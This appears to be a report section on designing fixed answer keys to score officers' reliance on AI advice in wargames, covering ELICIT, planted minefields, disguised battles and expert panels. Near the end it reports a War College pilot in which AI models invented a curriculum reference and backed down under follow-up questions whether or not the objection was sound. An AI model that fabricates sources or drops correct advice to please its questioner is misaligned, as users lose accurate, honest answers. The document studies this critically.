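If a scenario's designer has already decided where the enemy's guns are, the umpire's beliefs about them don't affect the answer. The designer can fix an answer in advance by inventing a fact and hiding it, disguising a historical battle, or asking experts to agree on the best response. An invented fact gives the most dependable answer key because the designer decides what is true in the scenario.

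### ELICIT

The US Defense Department sponsored ELICIT, an online game in which players pool clues about a fictitious terrorist attack to work out who will attack, what the target is, and where and when the attack will happen. *Trust-Mistrust as a Design Contingency* (Powley and Nissen, 2009) used a version with 17 players per group. Each player received two clues at the start, a third after five minutes and a fourth after ten, for a total of 68 clues. No player could solve the problem alone, and the group could not solve it until the last clues arrived. Players could send a clue to a colleague or post it on a shared screen, and the software logged each action and its time.

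Scoring requires no military judgment, since a player gets one point each for the right attacker, target and place, and a third of a point each for the right month, day and time. The accuracy score is the total divided by four. A player who gets everything except the month and time therefore scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/3) / 4 = 0.83. Speed is scored separately, relative to the slowest player, who took 2,872 seconds. A player who answered after 2,385 seconds scored (2,872 − 2,385) / 2,872 = 0.17. The International C2 Institute's *Experimental Laboratory for Investigating Collaboration, Information-sharing, and Trust* also lists the share of a player's answers that are correct, which would expose someone who keeps guessing.

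Powley and Nissen used the game to study trust among 136 graduate students, all military officers or government employees. Some groups read that their colleagues were capable and honest, while others read a warning about "moles and free-riders". Some groups worked in a hierarchy, where most players could see only one of four shared screens, and others worked in a flat organization without that limit. The flat groups that had read the reassuring text were the fastest and most accurate. In the hierarchy, which text the groups read made almost no difference to accuracy.

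The study examined trust in people, not machines, and its evidence is weaker than a sample of 136 suggests. The players seem to have formed eight groups of 17, two for each combination of text and organization. Players in a group share clues, so one bad inference can spread to many of them, but the analysis treated all 136 as independent. An instructor who scored officers individually within a team would have the same problem. Even with a perfect answer key, an officer whose teammates share more clues will see more of them and get a better score.

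ELICIT also has software players. In *Command & Control in Virtual Environments*, Wynn, Ruddy and Nissen tuned 17 of them to imitate individual participants in an earlier session. Three of those participants had been absent or idle. The software players at first produced 438 logged events, against the people's 600, and after six rounds of adjustment they produced 609. Some of that agreement came from errors that canceled out, since one software player logged 40 more events than its human model and another logged 27 fewer. The software players also worked on a different set of clues. No people played alongside them, so the experiment provides no evidence about how people treat an automated teammate.

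*Introduction to ELICIT* (Alberts, 2019), a set of slides for a NATO research group, describes a plan to mix people with "non-human intelligent collaborators". The initial results on the slides came from all-human teams.

*Calibrating trust to integrate intelligent agents into human teams* (Sycara, Lenox and Roberts, 1998) came closer, with a different task. People decided whether to shoot or clear a series of targets, and the data they needed was split between human and software teammates. The most transparent presentation of the software agent led to the best performance and the greatest reliance. People may have relied on the agent at the right moments, but if it was right more often than they were, even an indiscriminate increase in reliance would have improved performance.

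Researchers can write their own ELICIT problems, so they could probably turn the game into a test of reliance without much work. Suppose an AI aid reports in the fourth minute that the target is an embassy, which the designer knows is false. In the tenth minute, an officer receives a clue that the embassy will be empty on the day of the attack. An officer who accepts the aid's answer in the sixth minute is wrong but has no reason to doubt it, while one who accepts it in the twelfth has missed the evidence. Because the software logs the time of each clue and answer, the trainer can give one mark for whether the officer was right and another for whether the evidence the officer had supported the choice. The second mark meets Carafano's standard of judging commanders by what they knew.

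The trainer can also calculate how confident the officer should have been, more exactly than an umpire's ruling on a battle would allow. Suppose there are four possible targets, the aid names the right one 80% of the time, and its mistakes fall evenly on the other three. A clue that rules out two of the targets the aid did not name raises the chance that the aid is right to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.067) = 92%, while a clue that rules out the target it named lowers that chance to zero.

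### Hiding a fact in a free-play exercise

An officer who learns to check clues about a terrorist plot may not check a claim about a bridge while commanding a brigade. A designer can instead put the hidden fact inside an ordinary wargame and not score the outcome of the battle.

Instructors already have most of the tools for this. Kuehn (2021), in *Assessment Strategies for Educational Wargames*, interviewed experienced faculty at a school for mid-career officers, read the school's course documents and observed a faculty wargaming day. The faculty worried that winning would lead students to assume there had been one right answer. The faculty also had little control over where a free game went, so two students might never face the same problem. Kuehn noted that testing specific knowledge might require more scripting or written records during play. The faculty already used "injects", scripted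 events that an instructor introduces between turns. Teams also filled in turn sheets, which Kuehn suggested adapting to record reasoning or risk.

An inject can also deliver AI advice. Suppose the designer lays a minefield across the road to the northern crossing site, and the AI aid tells the major that the road is clear. The trainer could run it like this:

1. Choose a fact that no player can change before the major decides. The enemy commander can move a reserve on the first turn, but a minefield stays where it is.
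2. Give the major a way to check, such as an engineer report in the staff's files that mentions fresh digging beside the road.
3. Give half the class a version in which the road is clear and the aid is right. Otherwise, officers who distrust all AI will score best.
4. Have each officer write down, separately, whether they accept the claim and how sure they are, before any unit moves.
5. Mark the answer from the designer's file, whatever later happens at the river.

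Writing the answers separately also helps with a difficulty that Kuehn's faculty raised, which is that a team's decision hides what each member thought.

Free play can still spoil the item. If a scout drives up the road early and finds the mines, the major no longer needs to judge the aid's claim, and the trainer should drop the item. If the umpire forgets the minefield and lets the lead battalion pass, the aid will appear to the class to have been right. The designer's file still has the correct answer, but the instructor will have to show it to the class.

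Five such claims a day would give 20 decisions in a four-day exercise. If the aid is wrong in half of them, an officer who accepts everything will score 50%. Twenty decisions are usually enough to tell that officer from one who is right 80% of the time, but too few to rank the rest of the class. The decisions also cover only claims about the present and about what is feasible, because a hidden fact cannot show whether a forecast or a recommendation is right.

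### Disguised battles

A real battle seems to show how a whole plan fared against a real enemy, which a minefield on a map does not. On the night of January 20, 1944, the US 36th Infantry Division began crossing the Rapido River in Italy. Within two days the attack had failed, and the division had lost about 1,700 men. A designer could change the names, have an AI aid recommend the crossing, and count accepting that advice as an error. This requires no combat model, and officers may take the result more seriously than an umpire's opinion.

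But the Rapido crossing happened only once, so its failure doesn't show what the division should have done instead. Unlike most battles, it does allow a partial comparison. A few days later, another American division crossed farther upstream, where the river was shallow enough to ford. The comparison is loose because that division had different troops and met the Germans after the first attack.

Instructors know the famous battles, and a battle often becomes famous because a plan succeeded or failed spectacularly. A course built from these battles would also teach officers that bold advice leads to triumph or disaster more often than it does.

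An officer who recognizes the battle can also answer from memory, and so can the AI aid. If the aid recognizes 30% of the cases and is right on 95% of those but only 70% of the others, its accuracy in the course will be 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 77.5%. Officers will learn to expect that accuracy, but the aid will be right only 70% of the time about battles that haven't been fought yet.

The evidence that language models recognize disguised cases comes mainly from finance, where researchers want to know whether a model is forecasting a share price or remembering it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tested this by giving a model a company's name, stock symbol and a date, with no news, and asking about the outcome. The model often recalled outcomes from years in its training data and declined to answer about later years. The researchers also warned that removing names takes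 away some of the cues but leaves subtler ways for the model to recall the outcome.

Removing the names is difficult. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), researchers used software to strip names from a large body of training text, and the software missed 10–13% of the mentions. They also noted that a description can identify something uniquely even without its name. A Rapido scenario without names would still have a narrow, fast river, a monastery on a mountain above it and an amphibious landing up the coast two days later.

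The designer could disguise those details as well, but that can change the problem the officer has to solve. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) starts from the idea that a reader may need names and numbers as context to interpret a text. In a battle, they may determine the answer. If the designer makes the river four times as wide to hide its location, the engineers need a different bridge and more time, and the historical result no longer applies to the officer's case.

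A trainer can at least test whether the AI aid is relying on the names in a historical battle. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) describes a method for court cases in which a model replaces the case names in a passage with plausible false ones and leaves the facts and structure unchanged. The trainer could give the aid the same battle twice, first with the real names and then with false ones. If its advice gets worse, it was relying on the names. If the advice stays equally good, the aid may be reasoning well, or it may have recognized the battle from the terrain. Asking the aid which battle this resembles or using battles fought after its training ended would also help, although reliable records of recent fighting are hard to get.

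### Scoring against a panel of experts

Neither a planted minefield nor a historical battle like the Rapido can show whether a brigade should accept a risky recommendation today, so test writers often ask experts to answer such questions in advance.

A situational judgment test, which employers use in hiring, describes a problem at work and offers several responses. For the river crossing, a question might describe an AI aid that recommends the northern site, though its latest picture of the far bank is six hours old. The officer could accept, send scouts first, ask the aid what would change its answer, or choose the southern site. The officer earns points for picking or ranking the responses as the experts did. Test writers commonly drop questions on which the experts disagree, which also removes many of the decisions that officers find hard.

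Medical educators developed the script concordance test to keep those questions. It gives a doctor a tentative diagnosis and then a new finding, and asks how much the finding strengthens or weakens the diagnosis. A panel answers the same questions, and each answer earns credit in proportion to the number of panel members who chose it. The most popular answer earns one point. Suppose ten officers consider the advice to cross in the north and then learn that a drone has seen fresh wheel tracks on the far bank:

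| How the tracks change the case for the north | Officers who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Much weaker | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| Somewhat weaker | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| No change | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| Somewhat or much stronger | 0 | 0 |

This format suits scoring reliance because it tests whether an officer changes their mind about advice by a sensible amount. The panel doesn't need to be large, since Robert Gagnon and colleagues reported in 2005 that panels of more than ten members gave acceptable reliability and that going beyond 20 added little.

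However, the scoring has a serious weakness because it can give full credit to contradictory answers. This happens if five officers say the tracks make the case much weaker and five say somewhat stronger. Matthew Lineberry, Clarence Kreiter and Georges Bordage criticized this inconsistency in 2013. Worse, they found that panels seldom chose the ends of the scale, so a test-taker who answered "no change" to every question would have outscored most of the people who took the test as intended. An officer who did this would appear to have good judgment while ignoring all new information.

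A similar trick might work on a test from US Army staff training. Cianciolo and Sanders (2005), in *Diagnosing Shortfalls in War-Gaming Effectiveness*, gave National Guard officers a list of staff tasks and asked which of nine staff members had to share information for each. The correct answers came from doctrine and experts. The score was the number of staff members correctly picked, divided by the number who should have been picked. As they describe it, wrong picks were not penalized, so an officer who picked all nine every time would score 100%.

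The shortened version of that test had a very high internal consistency of 0.95, meaning that officers who did well on some questions also did well on the others. This might be because they knew the staff's roles, or because some officers ticked more boxes than others throughout. A five-question quiz on the purpose of staff wargaming had a consistency of only 0.38 among 20 people, though Cianciolo and Sanders calculated that it would reach 0.72 with 21 questions. Internal consistency doesn't measure whether the doctrine behind the answer key is correct.

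The psychologist Gary Klein's ShadowBox method puts more weight on the reasons. A trainee reads a scenario and, at several decision points, ranks the options and writes down why. The trainee then sees how a panel of experts ranked them and what the experts noticed. The score measures how closely the rankings match. Klein and Joseph Borders reported in 2016 that half a day of this training improved service members' match with the experts by 28%. That is a large gain for half a day, but the experts' rankings were used for both the training and the test. The result shows that trainees came to think more like the panel, but not whether they would decide better in the field. The written reasons are useful either way, because an officer who disagrees with the panel can see which fact the experts noticed and dispute it.

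*An Experimental Evaluation of Computational Techniques for Planning and Assessment* (2015) also used experts as the standard, in an exercise where military and civilian planners worked with computer models of an international intervention. Over time, the planners came to understand the situation more as the experts did. Their trust in the models clustered around the middle of the scale, which the researchers took to mean that the planners neither over-trusted nor distrusted the models. To support that conclusion, the researchers would have needed a record of when the models were right, because middling trust is too low for a model that is nearly always right and too high for one that is usually wrong.

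### When trusted experts disagree

In 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started In the Moment, a program for decisions on which trusted experts differ. Its main example is triage, where a medic with too few supplies has to choose whom to treat first. Researchers in the program measure how closely an algorithm's choices match the attributes of a particular human decision-maker, not whether they match one correct choice. They also measure whether people are more willing to delegate to an algorithm that matches in this way. In 2024 Brian Hu and colleagues published 62 triage scenarios for this kind of work, covering six attributes that include fairness and risk aversion.

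A trainer can borrow the idea by writing a separate answer key for each set of priorities. In the earlier example, the northern crossing was better on average but led to the loss of 60 vehicles one time in ten. A commander who wants the lowest average loss should accept advice to cross there, and one who cannot risk losing 60 vehicles should override it. Two experts who disagree about this crossing may both be right if they have different commanders in mind. Stating the commander's priorities in the scenario removes that disagreement and makes the question scorable.

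A second answer key works only when experts disagree about priorities. If one expert thinks the 60-vehicle disaster happens one time in ten and the other thinks it happens one time in three, they disagree about the enemy, and a second key would record that disagreement without resolving it. The trainer should therefore ask panel members for their estimates as well as their choices.

### A panel that passed everyone

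Students at the US Army War College take an oral examination in which faculty pick three questions from a list of 12 and then ask any follow-up questions they like. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes MilBench, a pilot at the college in which three expert panels, eight faculty members in all, gave this examination to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. None of the eight failed any of the models.

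If a panel passes every plan, its verdicts cannot help a trainer separate good advice from bad. Suppose 85% of an AI aid's plans are good. A plan that passes such a panel still has an 85% chance of being good. If the panel instead passed every good plan but rejected 60% of the bad ones, a pass would raise that chance to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.4) = 93%.

The War College's grades were more informative than its verdicts. On a scale where an A is 4.0 and a B is 3.0, Claude averaged 3.98 and the other three between 3.28 and 3.38. The gap was consistent across the three panels, so the examiners could evidently tell some performances from others. However, the statistical test overstated the certainty because it treated 57 grades from eight people as independent.

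The uniform pass also depended on the pilot's use of combined grades. A student has to earn at least a B in all three categories: integration of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication. ChatGPT received at least one B−, which would have failed a student.

Some passing answers contained factual errors. ChatGPT described an outdated procurement process as current and invented a reference to the college's curriculum. Gemini gave the wrong name for the US military's joint operating concept. Passing this examination therefore doesn't mean an officer could have safely accepted everything in the model's answers. Boyce and colleagues wrote that the examination measures a grasp of strategic frameworks, not independent decisions with serious consequences.

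All eight examiners knew they were grading AI, and their comments ranged from "among the best students I've seen in five years" to "barely passing". One examiner gave grades averaging in the A range, then predicted below-average to failing grades in a survey. Boyce and colleagues recommended calibrating examiners beforehand and having them grade anonymous transcripts.

Neither step would show whether the panel can recognize a bad answer, because no examinee in the pilot was known to deserve a fail. The easiest remedy is to include plans that are known to be bad. A trainer could give the panel 20 plans, ten of them with a fatal flaw added by the designer, such as a tank too heavy for the bridge. If the panel misses all ten, it probably catches fewer than about 26% of such flaws, and nobody should use its judgments as an answer key for them. Henley reported that the judges in the DASH 3 experiment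 passed only 48% of the human plans, so they were at least willing to reject plans.

When the faculty challenged them with follow-up questions, all four models tended to back down instead of defending their answers. Officers often test advice by pushing back on it, but if an AI aid backs down whether or not the objection is sound, its doing so is no evidence that the advice was bad.

### The price of fixing the answer

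The most obvious drawback of fixing answers in advance is that it limits the questions a designer can use. The designer can decide that the road is mined, but not that a frightened battalion will hold its ground, because the exercise is supposed to reflect how real battalions behave.

The evidence is also cleaner than in war. Once the last clues arrive, an ELICIT group always has enough information to solve the problem, and players soon realize this. Officers trained that way may expect a decisive clue and wait for it. A designer can include false reports, and problems whose correct answer is that nobody can tell yet, so that officers have to recognize when to stop looking.

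Answer keys can also leak. Suppose an officer who would normally be right 70% of the time has heard half the answers from last year's class. The officer will score 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 70% = 85% and beat an honest colleague who is right 80% of the time. If someone posts the scenario online, a later AI aid may have trained on it too. Instructors can vary the details between classes, putting the mines sometimes on the northern road and sometimes on the southern one, so that memorizing the answer doesn't help. The War College's examination has a similar protection, because students know the 12 opening questions in advance but can't prepare a script for the follow-ups.

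Designers make mistakes as well. A designer may record the road as mined in the file but give the staff a map that shows the minefield 2 km to the east. Such mistakes are easier to catch in a fixed-answer scenario than in an umpire's ruling, because many officers answer the same question and the trainer can compare their answers. If 60% of the weakest half of the class agree with the key on a question but only 20% of the strongest half do, the key is probably wrong or the wording misleading. Testing companies check their exams this way. The check fails if the strongest officers share the designer's misunderstanding, so someone who did not write the scenario should also try to solve it from the players' materials.

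### Narrow and correct or broad and doubtful

Defenders of fixed answers can reply that a narrow score is more useful than a broad one if the broad one is mostly noise. Whether they are right depends on how closely skill at judging narrow claims correlates with skill at judging open-ended advice, and on how many decisions the trainer can score.

Suppose officers' true accuracy on each kind of advice averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The trainer can score them on planted facts with a perfect key, or on open recommendations with a key that is wrong at random 25% of the time. The table shows how well each score correlates with the skill it is meant to measure. The last column shows how strongly the two skills must correlate before the planted facts become the better guide to open-ended judgment:

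| Decisions scored | Planted facts, perfect key | Open advice, key wrong 25% of the time | Correlation needed between the skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The narrow key is better when there are few decisions, even if the two skills are only moderately related. Random errors matter much less over 1,000 decisions, so the broad key is then better unless the skills are nearly the same. Most officers will face far fewer than 1,000 scored decisions, and marking a planted claim takes seconds, both of which favor the narrow key. The calculation also assumes, in the broad key's favor, that the umpire's mistakes are random and unrelated to the aid's.

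The same reasoning applies to training. An officer who correctly overrides bad advice about a minefield will never be told the override was wrong, so the feedback won't teach officers with good judgment to accept all advice. The evidence is poor on whether the habit of checking advice carries over to decisions about when to attack.

The closest large body of evidence comes from hiring. In 2007, Michael McDaniel and colleagues combined 118 results on situational judgment tests, covering nearly 25,000 people, and estimated a correlation of 0.26 with job performance. Matching an expert key therefore helps predict how well people do in open-ended work, but it accounts for only about 7% of the differences in their performance. The jobs were mostly civilian, and the studies measured whether high scorers performed better, not whether practicing on the test improved anyone's performance.

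Nobody appears to have published a test of whether officers who learn to judge AI advice on fixed-answer problems then judge it better on open-ended ones. An affordable test would train one group on planted facts, another on umpires' verdicts and a third on neither. Every officer would then decide whether to accept each of the same 20 recommendations on open-ended problems. The researchers would have checked these recommendations beforehand by replaying each alternative many times under varied assumptions. Detecting a difference between 70% and 80% accuracy would take about 290 decisions per group, or 15 officers, and somewhat more because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other.
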